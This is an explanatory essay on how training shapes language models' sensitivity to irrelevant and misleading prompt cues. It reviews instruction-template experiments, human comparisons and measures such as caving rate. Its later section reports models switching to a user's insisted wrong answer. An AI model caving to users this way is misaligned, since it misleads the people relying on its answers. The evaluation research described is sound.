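# How pretraining affects language models' sensitivity to spurious and misleading cues in prompts

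## Prompts, cues and the stages of training

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. People give it a prompt, such as a question or an instruction, and take the continuation as its answer. The answer should depend on what the prompt asks and the facts it supplies. In practice, it also depends on wording that has no bearing on the correct answer, such as a stray sentence before the question, a wrong description of the task, or a remark that happens to mention one of the possible answers. Here, a cue is text in a prompt that can shift the model's answer without giving real evidence for it.

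Models differ in which cues affect their answers. Some go wrong mainly when the cue concerns the subject of the question, others also go wrong after unrelated text, and some keep doing the intended task even when instructed to do a different one. There are four competing explanations of why models differ and how much of the difference comes from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The first three attribute it to word associations learned in pretraining, a mechanism that copies words from the prompt regardless of meaning, and habits added by later training. The fourth is that part of the effect comes from faulty measurement.

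### From prompt to answer

Models process text as tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average English token at roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Capitals and spaces matter, so "red", "Red" and "red" with a space before it can be three different tokens.

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for", after which an imagined model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. It answers questions the same way. After "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?" and a marker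 for the answer, "Charles" is a probable next token because the training text contains many questions followed by their answers. Once "Charles" has been added, "Darwin" becomes probable.

Researchers can therefore test a model without reading any free text. They wrap each test item in a template, which is fixed wording such as "Can we infer that ...?", and they choose target words, such as "yes" and "no", whose probabilities they read as the model's answer. Suppose a note on a door reads "The bakery closes at noon on Sundays", and the template asks whether we can infer that the bakery is shut at three o'clock on a Sunday. The right answer is yes, and the model gets the mark if

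P("yes" | prompt) > P("no" | prompt).

The vertical bar means "given", and "prompt" covers everything the model receives: the note, the template and any cue. A cue can reverse the order of the two numbers without overturning what the model has learned about opening hours, and a small shift is enough when the numbers are already close.

### What an attention head does

A cue at the start of a prompt can affect the answer only if its influence reaches the end, where the model computes the next token. Attention heads, components of the network that number many per layer, carry information from earlier tokens to the current position. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of the word "bank", which by itself suggests a financial institution. If "water", "mud" and "fish" are nearby, attention heads bring information from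 those words to the position of "bank", and the model's representation of it shifts towards a riverbank.

In the model each token has a vector, a list of numbers that every layer adds to. From the vector at the current position the head computes a query, *q*, which stands for the kind of information it is looking for. From each position *j* it computes a key, *k*<sub>j</sub>, which labels what that position has to offer, and a value, *v*<sub>j</sub>, which is the content it can pass on. The head then compares the query with every key and turns the results into weights. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight on position *j* is

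a<sub>j</sub> = exp(q · k<sub>j</sub>) / Σ<sub>i</sub> exp(q · k<sub>i</sub>).

The weights add up to one. The head adds up the values in these proportions and writes the result into the vector at the current position.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that where an attention head takes information from is separate from what it does with that information. The query and key determine the source, and the value determines what the head does with it. Neither step checks whether the earlier text is evidence for anything. An attention weight is high because the query and key match, and they match because such matches lowered the prediction error in training. The formula also never gives a weight of exactly zero, so even a pointless sentence gets some weight, though it may be too little to matter.

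### The stages of training

Pretraining begins with a network that knows nothing and a very large body of text. At each position the network predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Over a text of tokens *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub> and so on, it minimises

−Σ<sub>t</sub> log P(w<sub>t</sub> | w<sub>1</sub>, …, w<sub>t−1</sub>).

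Some older models, such as the BERT family, are instead pretrained to fill in a missing word from the text on both sides of it, as Jurafsky and Martin explain. Either way, the model is trained to predict text, and truth matters only as far as it helps prediction.

Mid-training is a late part of pretraining on a smaller, selected mixture of data, often with synthetic worked solutions. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and treats mid-training as a separate phase between pretraining and post-training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the mixture for their fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. About a fifth of it is synthetic mathematics, about 14 per cent synthetic questions with answers, about 8 per cent written-out reasoning, and 6 per cent instructions with responses.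 No such list is public for most commercial models. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, observe that frontier models now include a mid-training stage but that developers have published little about how they build it.

A model at the end of pretraining, including any mid-training, is a base model. Post-training is the later training that turns it into an assistant. It usually starts with instruction tuning, which still trains the model to predict tokens, but only those in good responses to instructions. Preference training uses a prompt with two responses, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Post-training also introduces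 the chat format, which adds special markers to a plain-text prompt to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins.

Pretraining uses far more tokens than the later stages. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 150 billion of mid-training and 45 billion of post-training. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open family from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens and mid-trained on about 1.9 trillion. Post-training may still influence a model out of proportion to its token count, because it comes last and works directly on how the model responds to prompts.

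Some base models have also been trained on instructions. Olmo 3's mid-training included instruction data, and K2-Horizon's included examples of agents at work, already in the model's chat format. The K2-Horizon developers also put data in the style of instruction tuning into the pretraining corpus itself. If a recent base model responds to a cue as an assistant would, it may have learned to do so from this material rather than from general web text. The distinction between base and post-trained models is still useful, but it separates two kinds of training less cleanly than it did in 2021.

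### Two ways of sorting cues

An irrelevant cue has no connection in meaning to the question, the task or the answers. A related misleading cue shares the subject of the question or task but points to a wrong answer or a wrong task. Either kind can be task-level, misstating what the model is asked to do, or answer-level, pushing the model towards a particular wrong answer. Cues of all four combinations can be added to the bakery question, whose right answer is yes.

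| | Related | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| **Task-level** | The template asks whether the note "can be paraphrased as" the statement about three o'clock | The template asks whether the note is sports news |
| **Answer-level** | "The café next door stays open until five on Sundays" comes before the note | "There is no milk in the fridge" comes before the note |

The task-level examples follow templates by Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*. They call the paraphrase template moderately misleading and the sports template extremely misleading. They reserve "irrelevant" for templates that replace the instruction with an unrelated remark, such as one about boiling bonito flakes for stock. Such a remark leaves the task unstated instead of misstating it. By the definition above, both the sports question and the remark about stock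 are irrelevant, since neither relates to inference.

A result for one cell of the table need not hold for another, partly because good behaviour differs between cells. In the café and milk examples, a model should ignore the cue. Under the paraphrase template, the tester marks "yes" as correct because inference was the intended task. But the note about closing at noon is not a paraphrase of a statement about three o'clock, so a model that followed the prompt would answer "no" and be marked wrong. A high score under a misleading instruction may mean that the model recognised the intended task from the item, or that the instruction had hardly any effect. In the second case, there is no particular reason to expect the model to ignore the cue in the café example.

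The cues also work differently. The sentence about milk can favour "no" only because it contains that word, whereas the café sentence doesn't contain it and has to act through the relation in meaning between "open" and "shut". A training method that taught a model to discount text on other subjects would stop the milk sentence from affecting its answer, but not the café sentence.

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, criticise earlier work for treating everything "irrelevant" as one category. Their example is the unfinished sentence "Greece is located on the continent of". Neither "Messi is a football player" nor "Japan is in Asia" supplies the missing word, but there is little reason to expect them to have the same effect. They add a third case, "Greece is in Asia", which is false and names the wrong answer. Cases like this are harder to judge because a statement in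 a prompt, like a user's opinion, is normally some evidence for what it states. It is only a cue when the experimenter has inserted it without regard to the truth, and the model has no sure way to detect this.

### Why cues help in ordinary text

Words that appear near each other are usually related. Jurafsky and Martin connect this with the distributional hypothesis, a 1950s theory that part of a word's meaning can come from the words around it. Someone who has seen "hard" near "decision" and "steep hill", and then sees "difficult" in the same places, can work out that the two words mean something similar. Language models use the same regularities to predict words. In Jurafsky and Martin's example "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by", the three names make "flowers" an excellent guess. A model that ignored the names would predict less accurately, and pretraining would adjust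 it to use them.

Even text that seems irrelevant can help. The prompt "In Argentina, people speak the language of" could continue with "Spanish", but also with "love" or "football". Niu and colleagues put a sentence about Russia and the Russian language before it. The added sentence contains no facts about Argentina, but it shows that "language" is meant literally.

Pretraining rewards whatever predicts well on average. Another of the textbook's examples is "The professor said that", followed by "he". A model trained on many such pairings may associate professors with men, although nothing in the word's meaning requires it. "Professor" is then a spurious cue, because its influence comes from an accidental regularity in the training data and not from what the task requires. Elhage and colleagues describe a smaller case of the same trade-off in very simple models. Suppose one attention head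 attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", which helps the model predict "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". The head's contribution to the prediction depends only on "keep", so it must raise "mind" and "bay" in both places, which also makes "keep in bay" more probable. The association still improves prediction overall because the correct phrases are common and the wrong ones are rare.

In a test with misleading cues, the experimenter picks items in which the nearby words point to the wrong answer, so a habit that lowered the error over trillions of training tokens now lowers the score. It is not obvious that a base model's wrong answers should count as errors. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that a base model's outputs are plausible continuations and not necessarily attempts at a correct answer. A good textbook may print a wrong answer to explain the mistake, so a base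 model that continues a question with a wrong answer may be predicting text quite well. They conclude that findings about base models do not automatically hold for post-trained ones. Their argument is a good reason to be cautious about calling a base model a poor reasoner. It matters less for working out where a cue gets its influence, because if the cue already shifts the probabilities in a base model, post-training cannot have caused that shift.

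Two models pretrained on different text could respond to different cues even before post-training, because each text puts different words together. But finished assistants from different developers usually also differ in size, mid-training and post-training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of pretraining. Comparing a base model with its own post-trained version is better. It is better still to compare models that share everything except the training text, or that share the text and differ in size. Four of the K2-Horizon models, for example, differ in size but share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens.

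## The finding to be explained: models that learn from irrelevant and misleading instructions

In 2021 the usual explanation of why prompts worked was that models use them as instructions, much as people do. Webson and Pavlick give the example of a person who sees "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet" next to "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq", and earns a reward for correctly replying 0 or 1. The person would need many attempts to work out what the reward is for, but would know the task at once if the experimenter asked whether the second sentence is definitely correct given the first. If models also use prompts as instructions, they should learn a task from fewer examples when the prompt describes it properly than when the prompt describes another task or none.

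Webson and Pavlick found that irrelevant text often worked as well as a proper instruction. Misleading instructions did more harm, but which ones were harmful depended on the model. In their 2021 abstract, they wrote that models learn just as fast with many bad prompts as with good ones, but they changed "learn" to the more cautious "can learn" in the version published in 2022.

### The task and the templates

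The task is natural language inference, in which a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. Most of the results come from Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE), a collection of expert-labelled pairs. A model that answered "yes" to every test pair would score 52.7 per cent.

Webson and Pavlick wrote templates in five categories and finished them before running the tests, so they could not adjust the wording to suit the results.

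| Category | Templates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructive | 10 | *premise* Are we justified in saying that "*hypothesis*"? |
| Moderately misleading | 5 | *premise* Can that be paraphrased as: "*hypothesis*"? |
| Extremely misleading | 5 | *premise* Is the sentiment positive? *hypothesis* |
| Irrelevant | 5 | *premise* Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. "*hypothesis*"? |
| Null | 2, plus 4 for ALBERT only | *premise* *hypothesis* |

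A moderately misleading template describes a task close to inference, but a model that actually did that task would give many wrong answers. One of the authors labelled 30 of the training pairs by hand and found 17 entailments but only one paraphrase. An extremely misleading template describes a task unrelated to inference. All comparisons between categories use "yes" and "no" as the target words.

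### The models and how they learned

The smallest model, ALBERT, has 235 million parameters and learned by filling in missing words. T5 also began that way, but the version in this study had further pretraining on next-token prediction. Webson and Pavlick used it in sizes of 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. GPT-3 was the largest model, at 175 billion.

T0 is an instruction-tuned version of T5. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) introduced it, along with a variant called T0++. T0 was trained on 39 datasets rewritten as prompts, and T0++ on 55. Inference datasets were left out of both sets, so inference was a new task for both models. T5 and T0 are useful to compare because they share their pretraining and differ only in their later training.

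A "shot" is a labelled example. In this study, few-shot learning meant briefly training every model except GPT-3 on 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 extra examples, each written in the template under test, which changed the model's parameters. GPT-3 instead received 16 examples inside the prompt, and its parameters stayed fixed. Cost limited the 11-billion-parameter models to 0 and 16 shots. Four random seeds determined which examples the models trained on, and every template got the same examples within a seed. GPT-3 had only one run per template.

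Webson and Pavlick first tested for any difference among the categories with analysis of variance and its rank-based equivalent, the Kruskal–Wallis test. If they found one, they compared pairs of categories with a t-test and a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, at a threshold of 0.05 corrected for the number of comparisons. They add that a non-significant result doesn't prove two categories equal, and that their argument depends on the gaps being small.

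### Irrelevant templates work about as well as instructions

These are the median accuracies on RTE, in per cent.

| Model | Shots | Instructive | Irrelevant | Moderately misleading | Extremely misleading | Null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 32 | 70.2 | 72.9 | 65.2 | 70.8 | 63.2 |
| T5, 3B | 32 | 62.3 | 63.4 | 60.1 | 61.9 | 59.4 |
| T0, 3B | 32 | 75.5 | 76.0 | 74.9 | 72.6 | 69.7 |
| T5, 11B | 16 | 66.8 | 64.3 | 59.6 | 59.9 | 55.6 |
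| T0, 11B | 16 | 79.4 | 79.1 | 79.4 | 74.0 | 69.9 |
| T0++, 11B | 16 | 83.2 | 82.7 | 81.6 | 80.5 | 75.1 |
| GPT-3, 175B | 16 | 65.3 | 61.0 | 65.0 | 61.7 | below 50 |

In the first three rows, the models did slightly better with the remarks about zoning, stock and Middle English than with proper instructions. For the two larger T0 models, the scores were within a point of each other. None of the few-shot comparisons between instructive and irrelevant templates showed a significant difference. The pattern also held on Adversarial NLI, a harder inference dataset, where ALBERT given 256 examples scored 46.3 per cent with instructive templates and 47.0 with irrelevant ones.

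"No practical difference" between instructive and irrelevant templates is a fair description of the results for ALBERT and T0, but an optimistic one for T5 11B and GPT-3. With irrelevant templates, the median was 2.5 points lower for T5 11B and 4.3 points lower for GPT-3. T5 11B's scores varied so much from run to run that the middle half of its instructive results spanned nearly 15 points, and GPT-3 had few runs to compare. A test on such data could easily miss a real difference of a few points.

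The irrelevant templates also hint at the task through their punctuation. Webson and Pavlick put the hypothesis in quotation marks followed by a question mark, to match the instructive templates. A passage followed by a quoted claim and a question mark looks like a request to say whether the claim is true. When they removed this punctuation, ALBERT and T0 3B did substantially worse with the irrelevant templates, but about as well as before with the instructive ones. So for these two models, the comparison is partly between an instruction in words and a hint in punctuation. For T5 3B, removing the punctuation had no effect with the irrelevant templates and improved performance with the instructive ones at 32 and 64 shots.

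### Different models stumble over different misleading templates

T0 did better with moderately misleading templates than with extremely misleading ones, at both sizes. ALBERT and T5 3B did better with the extremely misleading ones. T5 11B did about equally well with both kinds, scoring about 7 points lower than with proper instructions. GPT-3 also showed no clear difference between the two, but neither was significantly worse than proper instructions. The smallest T5 showed no significant differences between any of the categories, and it barely learned the task from the smaller sets of examples.

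The split is a few points and mostly disappears with more training examples. With 32 examples, ALBERT did 5.6 points better with extremely misleading templates than with moderately misleading ones, but with 128 examples the gap was half a point. For T5 3B, the same gap was 3.8 points with 64 examples and had vanished by 128. T0 3B did better with the moderately misleading templates, by about 2 points with 32 examples and 1 point with 128. T0 11B had the largest gap in favour of the moderately misleading templates, 5.4 points, but Webson and Pavlick tested that model only with 16 examples.

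The tests compare each misleading category with the instructive one, but not with each other, so a significant result for only one of them doesn't show that the two misleading categories differ. At 16 shots, T0++ had a lower median on the extremely misleading templates than on the moderately misleading ones, but only the moderately misleading ones were significantly worse than the instructive ones. Scores on the extremely misleading templates were more spread out, so the tests did not detect the drop. Taken alone, the significance results look like the reverse of T0's pattern and wrongly suggest that T0++ copes better with extremely misleading instructions.

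The clearest comparison is between T5 3B and T0 3B, which have the same pretraining. T5 3B did better with extremely misleading templates and T0 3B with moderately misleading ones. If this difference is real, instruction tuning produced it, so even in the study that started the discussion, pretraining can't fully explain which misleading instructions do harm.

### Results without any examples

With no examples, every model outside the T0 family scored only a little above chance. Equal scores under good and bad templates mean little when a model can't do the task under either. The three T0 models could do it, but they behaved differently from one another. The figures below are averages of the accuracies Webson and Pavlick list for individual templates.

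| Model, zero shots | Instructive | Moderately misleading | Extremely misleading | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0, 3B | 65.7 | 65.3 | 64.8 | 60.5 |
| T0, 11B | 75.7 | 71.0 | 61.4 | 63.1 |
| T0++, 11B | 82.4 | 73.1 | 63.5 | 57.7 |

T0 3B did almost equally well whether the template gave an instruction for inference, paraphrase or sentiment analysis. T0++, which had the most instruction tuning, was the only model in the study with significant differences between instructive templates and every other category. It also did worst with irrelevant templates, which had done no harm after training on 16 examples, and scored about 50 per cent on three of the five, including the one about zoning. So the finding that irrelevant text works as well as an instruction applies mainly to models that have just trained on labelled examples, and a model can also learn what the task is from the labels.

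Webson and Pavlick nevertheless regard some of the T0++ results as alarming. The model scored 78 per cent when the template put "Is that grammatically correct?" between premise and hypothesis. All the sentences in RTE are grammatical, so a model that followed this template would always answer "yes" and score 52.7 per cent. T0++ also scored 78 per cent with the proper instruction "Are we justified in saying", but that was the lowest score among the ten instructive templates, the best of which reached 87. The example therefore compares the most successful misleading template with the least successful instruction. When the template asked whether the text was French, T0++ scored 48 per cent, close to the 47 per cent it would get by correctly answering "no" every time. T0++ may have followed the French template while ignoring the grammar one, and the average for the category does not show this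 difference.

### Target words matter more than the instruction

Webson and Pavlick then kept the template fixed and changed the answer words. Besides "yes" and "no", they tried words with similar meanings, such as "true" and "false" or "agree" and "disagree". They also tried arbitrary pairs, such as "cat" for entailment and "dog" for non-entailment, and reversed pairs, in which "no" stood for entailment and "yes" for non-entailment.

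After 32 examples, ALBERT's median accuracy with its best instructive template was 22.2 points higher when the answer words were "yes"/"no" than when they were "no"/"yes". No difference between template categories in the table of few-shot medians is nearly as large, except perhaps GPT-3's drop without a template. The answer words could even matter more than the instruction. T0 3B learned much faster from a template that asked whether the paragraph started with "the" and used "yes" and "no" as answers than from a correct instruction that used "cat" and "dog".

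A person would find the second version easier, since a few examples are enough to show that "cat" means the claim follows. Webson and Pavlick cite an experiment in which adults given no verbal instructions reached 60 per cent accuracy within 18 trials on an arbitrary pairing of quantities with shapes. With many of the arbitrary word pairs, the models struggled to reach a median of 60 per cent after 64 examples, even though they could see the same examples many times.

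The slower learning with reversed words shows that the models had learned something about what "yes" and "no" mean. But they were also much slower with "agree" and "disagree", which should be nearly as good, and the gap did not close until 256 examples. Adding a hint such as "True or false?" to the template often lowered the score. GPT-3 was inconsistent even about capital letters. On the same item, it often gave "yes" a higher probability than "no" but "Yes" a lower one than "No". A good score on this task thus depends heavily on an existing link between particular words and the idea that a claim is true. Models can build on such a link when learning from few-shot examples, but they are slow to replace it.

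### Competence, compliance and spurious features

Accuracy can't show directly whether a model has understood an instruction, and Webson and Pavlick discuss several other explanations for their results. One is that the models may not be able to do the task. Someone who understands an instruction perfectly will score no better with it if the task is too hard for them. This is a real problem for the zero-shot results of models without instruction tuning, which is why the study concentrates on few-shot learning, where the models reach respectable accuracies.

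A subtler form of the competence objection is that no model may ever work out whether one sentence follows from another. They might all rely on shortcuts, such as the number of words the sentences share. If so, the instruction would start to matter only once they had learned real inference. Webson and Pavlick reply that ALBERT, after training on RTE, did reasonably well on HANS, a dataset of sentence pairs built so that such shortcuts fail. This result, which they call preliminary, makes it unlikely that the models rely entirely on shortcuts, but they could still rely on them a good deal.

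Another possible explanation is lack of compliance, meaning that the models ignore the template. Webson and Pavlick answer that all the categories should then give the same results, but null templates did far worse than the rest, and misleading ones often did worse than instructive ones. These results show that the extra text has an effect, but not that the effect comes from the text's meaning, because the irrelevant templates differ from the null ones in punctuation as well as words, and punctuation made a large difference for ALBERT and T0.

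A third reading combines the other two, so that the models respond to the template to some extent but use spurious features of the examples more easily than they carry out the instruction. By itself this can't explain the gaps between templates either, since within each seed all the templates came with the same examples and so the same spurious features. Webson and Pavlick conclude that features of the template may interact with features of the examples, and they offer the punctuation effect as a possible case. They leave open whether an instruction's meaning makes some patterns in the examples easier to learn than others, even if the model doesn't carry out the instruction as a person would.

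Punctuation might also contribute to the split on misleading templates. Most of the moderately misleading templates put the hypothesis in quotation marks, while most of the extremely misleading ones have only a question mark. This explanation fits T0, which did worse on the templates without quotation marks, but not ALBERT, which was also sensitive to the punctuation and did better with less of it.

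### Could T0's training explain its side of the split?

T0's instruction tuning included tasks from both kinds of misleading template. Sanh and colleagues list three paraphrase datasets and five sentiment datasets in its training data, as well as datasets for summarisation and for classifying news by topic, including sport. A lack of sentiment training therefore cannot explain why T0 copes with the paraphrase template but stumbles over the sentiment template.

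The prompts for these tasks had different forms, however. A paraphrase prompt presented two sentences, and the answer was nearly always "yes" or "no". One asked "Is that a paraphrase of the following sentence?", which is almost the same as one of the moderately misleading templates. A sentiment prompt presented a single review, and the answer was usually "positive" or "negative", although a few prompts used "yes" and "no". For topic classification, the answer was the name of a topic. So a moderately misleading template may lead T0 to compare two texts and answer "yes" or "no", which is most of what inference requires. An extremely misleading template may instead lead it to judge one text, which the few-shot examples then have to correct. Neither ALBERT nor T5 had this training, which would explain why they don't share T0's pattern.

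This inference is untested, and the evidence for it is mixed. The two 11-billion-parameter models support it, since at zero shots both scored about 10 points higher with moderately misleading templates than with extremely misleading ones. But T0 3B, which had the same training, showed almost no such difference at zero shots. Paraphrase is also not particularly close to natural language inference. Sanh and colleagues point out that a paraphrase has to hold in both directions and an entailment only in one, and they cite research in which training on a paraphrase dataset before RTE lowered the RTE score. If training on paraphrase helped T0, the shape of the prompt probably helped more than the task did. Consistent with this, T0 11B scored 73 per cent at zero shots when the template asked about paraphrase and 71 to 72 when it asked about overlapping words, a task that isn't on its training list.

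One way to test the idea would be to instruction-tune T5 again with the sentiment prompts rewritten as yes-or-no questions about two texts. If it is right, the gap should shrink, whereas under the punctuation account the gap should remain unless the extremely misleading templates also got quotation marks.

Instruction tuning may also have made T0 less sensitive to wording in general. Sanh and colleagues asked volunteers for varied and creative prompts and trained T0 on an average of eight per dataset to make it robust to phrasing. Training on several prompts per dataset instead of one reduced the variation in performance between prompts on 7 of 11 test datasets. Webson and Pavlick suggest that T0 is in a sense too robust. Training a model to give the same answer under many phrasings could teach it to ignore differences in wording, including those that change the task.

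### What people do with the same instructions

In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested the 2021 argument's assumption that people would do badly with irrelevant or misleading instructions. They recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and received 597 responses. They dropped 93 from people who answered the five questions in less than about 33 seconds, leaving 504.

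Each participant saw one test item, so nobody could learn the task from earlier ones. Four control items followed it. The researchers made 194 test items from 22 lightly edited templates from the earlier study, and at least three people answered each item. They chose easy, unambiguous sentence pairs, and for the misleading templates they chose pairs on which inference and the task in the template required opposite answers. One item paired a sentence giving the terms for male and female rabbits, buck and doe, with the false claim that a female rabbit is called a buck. The template asked whether the two texts had many similar words. Someone who followed the template would answer "yes", but someone who did inference would answer "no". The 2021 experiments did not control individual items in this way, so a right answer there could come from doing either task.

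T0++, Flan-T5 (another instruction-tuned T5, whose training did include inference), and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received the same items. With irrelevant templates, people, like the models, ignored the stray remark and did inference about as well as with a proper instruction. When the remark was about Middle English inflections, people answered 79 per cent of the items correctly, compared with 83 per cent for both T0++ and Flan-T5, 75 per cent for GPT-4 and 67 per cent for GPT-3.5. People's accuracy varied less between irrelevant templates than the models' did.

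People and most of the models responded differently to misleading templates. People tended to do what the template asked, so they scored low on inference. When a template asked whether two texts had the same meaning, none of the people gave the answer that inference would require, while T0++ and GPT-4 gave it every time and Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 gave it 60 per cent of the time. Across all the misleading templates, GPT-4 was closer to people than the other models were, but its scores varied a great deal between templates. Each misleading template had only five sentence pairs, so GPT-4's score on any single template is a rough estimate.

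People did not always follow the instructions either. Two control items tested whether participants could do the tasks named in the misleading templates, and only 238 of the 504 got both right. Among those 238, inference scores under misleading templates were much lower still. This supports the researchers' reading that low scores come from following the instruction rather than from being bad at inference. It also means that the overall human scores average over careful and careless readers.

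Webson and colleagues no longer count high accuracy with irrelevant prompts against a model, because people achieve it too, but they still treat failure to follow misleading instructions as a fault. They also cite other groups who found that incoherent prompts worked well on different tasks, including a dozen question-answering and pronoun datasets. Those results need the same comparison with people before they can count as evidence of a fault.

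A small pilot experiment weakens the few-shot evidence that models treat misleading instructions differently from people. Webson and colleagues gave each student 32 items with the same instruction throughout. One student had the paraphrase template and was told after each answer whether it was correct for the inference task. This student soon switched from judging paraphrases to judging whether the second text was true given the first. A student with the same template but no feedback kept judging paraphrases. Of two students who had feedback and the grammar template, one worked out the real task and the other remained confused. Only eight students received feedback, so these results are little more than anecdotes. Still, a person who learns from labels to disregard a bad instruction is doing roughly what T0 does after 16 or 32 examples. The evidence for a difference between models and people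 therefore comes mainly from the zero-shot tests, a smaller body of results than the 2021 paper relied on.

The agreement on irrelevant text may also depend on the choice of task. Webson and colleagues acknowledge that inference may be an unusually natural default, because people who read a passage and then a claim readily ask themselves whether the claim is true. If the intended task were to rate sentiment or spot paraphrases, people given a remark about zoning might not know what to do, and a model that still did the intended task would then be behaving quite differently from them.

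## How susceptibility is measured, and the view that much of it is a measurement artefact

Webson and Pavlick compared average accuracies under different templates, but an average can't show which answers a cue changed. In a paired design, the experimenter can see this by asking a model the same question twice, once with the cue and once without, and comparing the two answers. Both conditions use the same questions, so neither can end up with easier ones.

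Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, built such pairs from four public multiple-choice benchmarks by adding a cue that points to a wrong option. The cue may be a user's remark ("I think the answer is B"), a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, or an example earlier in the prompt that gives the same question a wrong label. Pairs built this way need checking. In 24 per cent of the items with a user's remark, the two versions were identical after data preparation. Gupta and colleagues excluded these items from their rates because the cue was missing and could not have affected the model's answer.

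### Four measures

Suppose a test has *N* questions, and a model answers *C*<sub>0</sub> of them correctly without the cue and *C*<sub>1</sub> with it. The fall in accuracy is

accuracy loss = (C<sub>0</sub> − C<sub>1</sub>) / N.

The caving rate counts only right answers that turn into the particular wrong answer the cue points to. If *T* is the correct answer and *X* the cued one,

caving rate = (number of questions that go from T to X) / C<sub>0</sub>.

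Both measures ignore shifts too small to change the answer. Susceptibility includes them, because it uses probabilities:

Δp<sub>X</sub> = P(X | question with cue) − P(X | question alone),

averaged over the questions. Suppose the cue raises the probability of *X* from 0.10 to 0.35 and lowers that of *T* from 0.80 to 0.55. The model still gives the right answer, but Δp<sub>X</sub> is 0.25. The caving rate, by contrast, depends on how close the model already was to the wrong answer as well as on the strength of the cue.

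The last measure needs no cued answer. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, write the same task in several equivalent formats *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and take the gap between the best and worst accuracy:

spread = max<sub>i</sub> A(p<sub>i</sub>) − min<sub>i</sub> A(p<sub>i</sub>).

Spread can never be negative, so chance variation always adds to it, and it tends to grow with the number of formats tested. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 formats to 20 would raise the spread by at least 5 points on about 17 per cent of tasks. Spreads are therefore comparable only if they come from similar numbers of formats and questions.

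### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 200 four-option questions. It gets 140 right without the cue, and 35 of those switch to the cued answer when the cue is present. Some other answers change too.

| Without the cue | Questions | Same answer with the cue | Switch to the cued answer | Switch to the correct answer | Switch to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
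| Correct | 140 | 100 | 35 | – | 5 |
| Wrong | 60 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

The caving rate is 35/140, or 25 per cent. Accuracy falls by 15 percentage points, from 140 correct answers to 110. The loss would have been 17.5 points if only those 35 answers had changed, but the model also lost 5 other right answers and gained 10. In total, the model switched to the cued answer on 55 questions, including 20 it already had wrong, and changed its answer on 70. A report could truthfully describe this model as changing 35 per cent of its answers, caving on 25 per cent of the questions it first had right, or losing 15 points of accuracy.

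The gap between these measures can be much wider in real data. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave four open-weight models difficult research questions with passages that contained the answer. In one condition, a user insisted on a wrong answer that the model had given earlier without the passages. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b fell by 12.6 points. But of the 468 questions it had answered correctly without the user's claim, it switched to the claimed answer on only 19, a caving rate of 4 per cent, and declined to answer 34. Nemotron, a smaller model, lost 32.9 points and switched on 166 of 383 questions, or 43 per cent. The models failed in different ways, with gpt-oss mostly declining to answer and Nemotron mostly agreeing with the user, but accuracy alone would suggest only a difference in degree.

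### When a model gets few questions right

Suppose a second invented model answers 60 of the 200 questions correctly and switches to the cued answer on 15 of those. Its caving rate is also 25 per cent, but its raw count of switches is 15 instead of 35, and they lower its accuracy by only 7.5 points. The weaker model looks more resistant by raw count and accuracy drop only because it had fewer correct answers to lose. Its caving rate is also less certain, with a rough 95 per cent interval of 14 to 36 per cent, compared with 18 to 32 for the first model.

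Guessing makes the problem worse. A model that guesses among four options gets about 50 of 200 questions right by luck. If any change to the prompt makes it guess again, it will choose the cued option on about a quarter of those 50, giving a caving rate of about 25 per cent even if the content of the cue has no influence. The experimenter can correct for this by replacing the cue with neutral text, measuring how often answers still change to *X*, and subtracting that rate from the caving rate.

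Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, make a similar correction for models that grade text. They take a model's agreement across two wordings of a prompt and subtract its agreement with itself when the identical prompt is repeated. They warn that this fails for very inconsistent models, which can look stable because their self-agreement is already so low that rewording the prompt can barely reduce it. They don't interpret results where self-agreement is below 90 per cent.

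Differences in accuracy can also distort comparisons between models. Four of the six base models that Gupta and colleagues tested answered hardly any questions correctly in chat format, so they had few correct answers that a cue could change. The researchers therefore compare two models only on questions that both answer correctly without the cue. These questions are probably easier than average, which may make both models look more resistant than they would on the full test.

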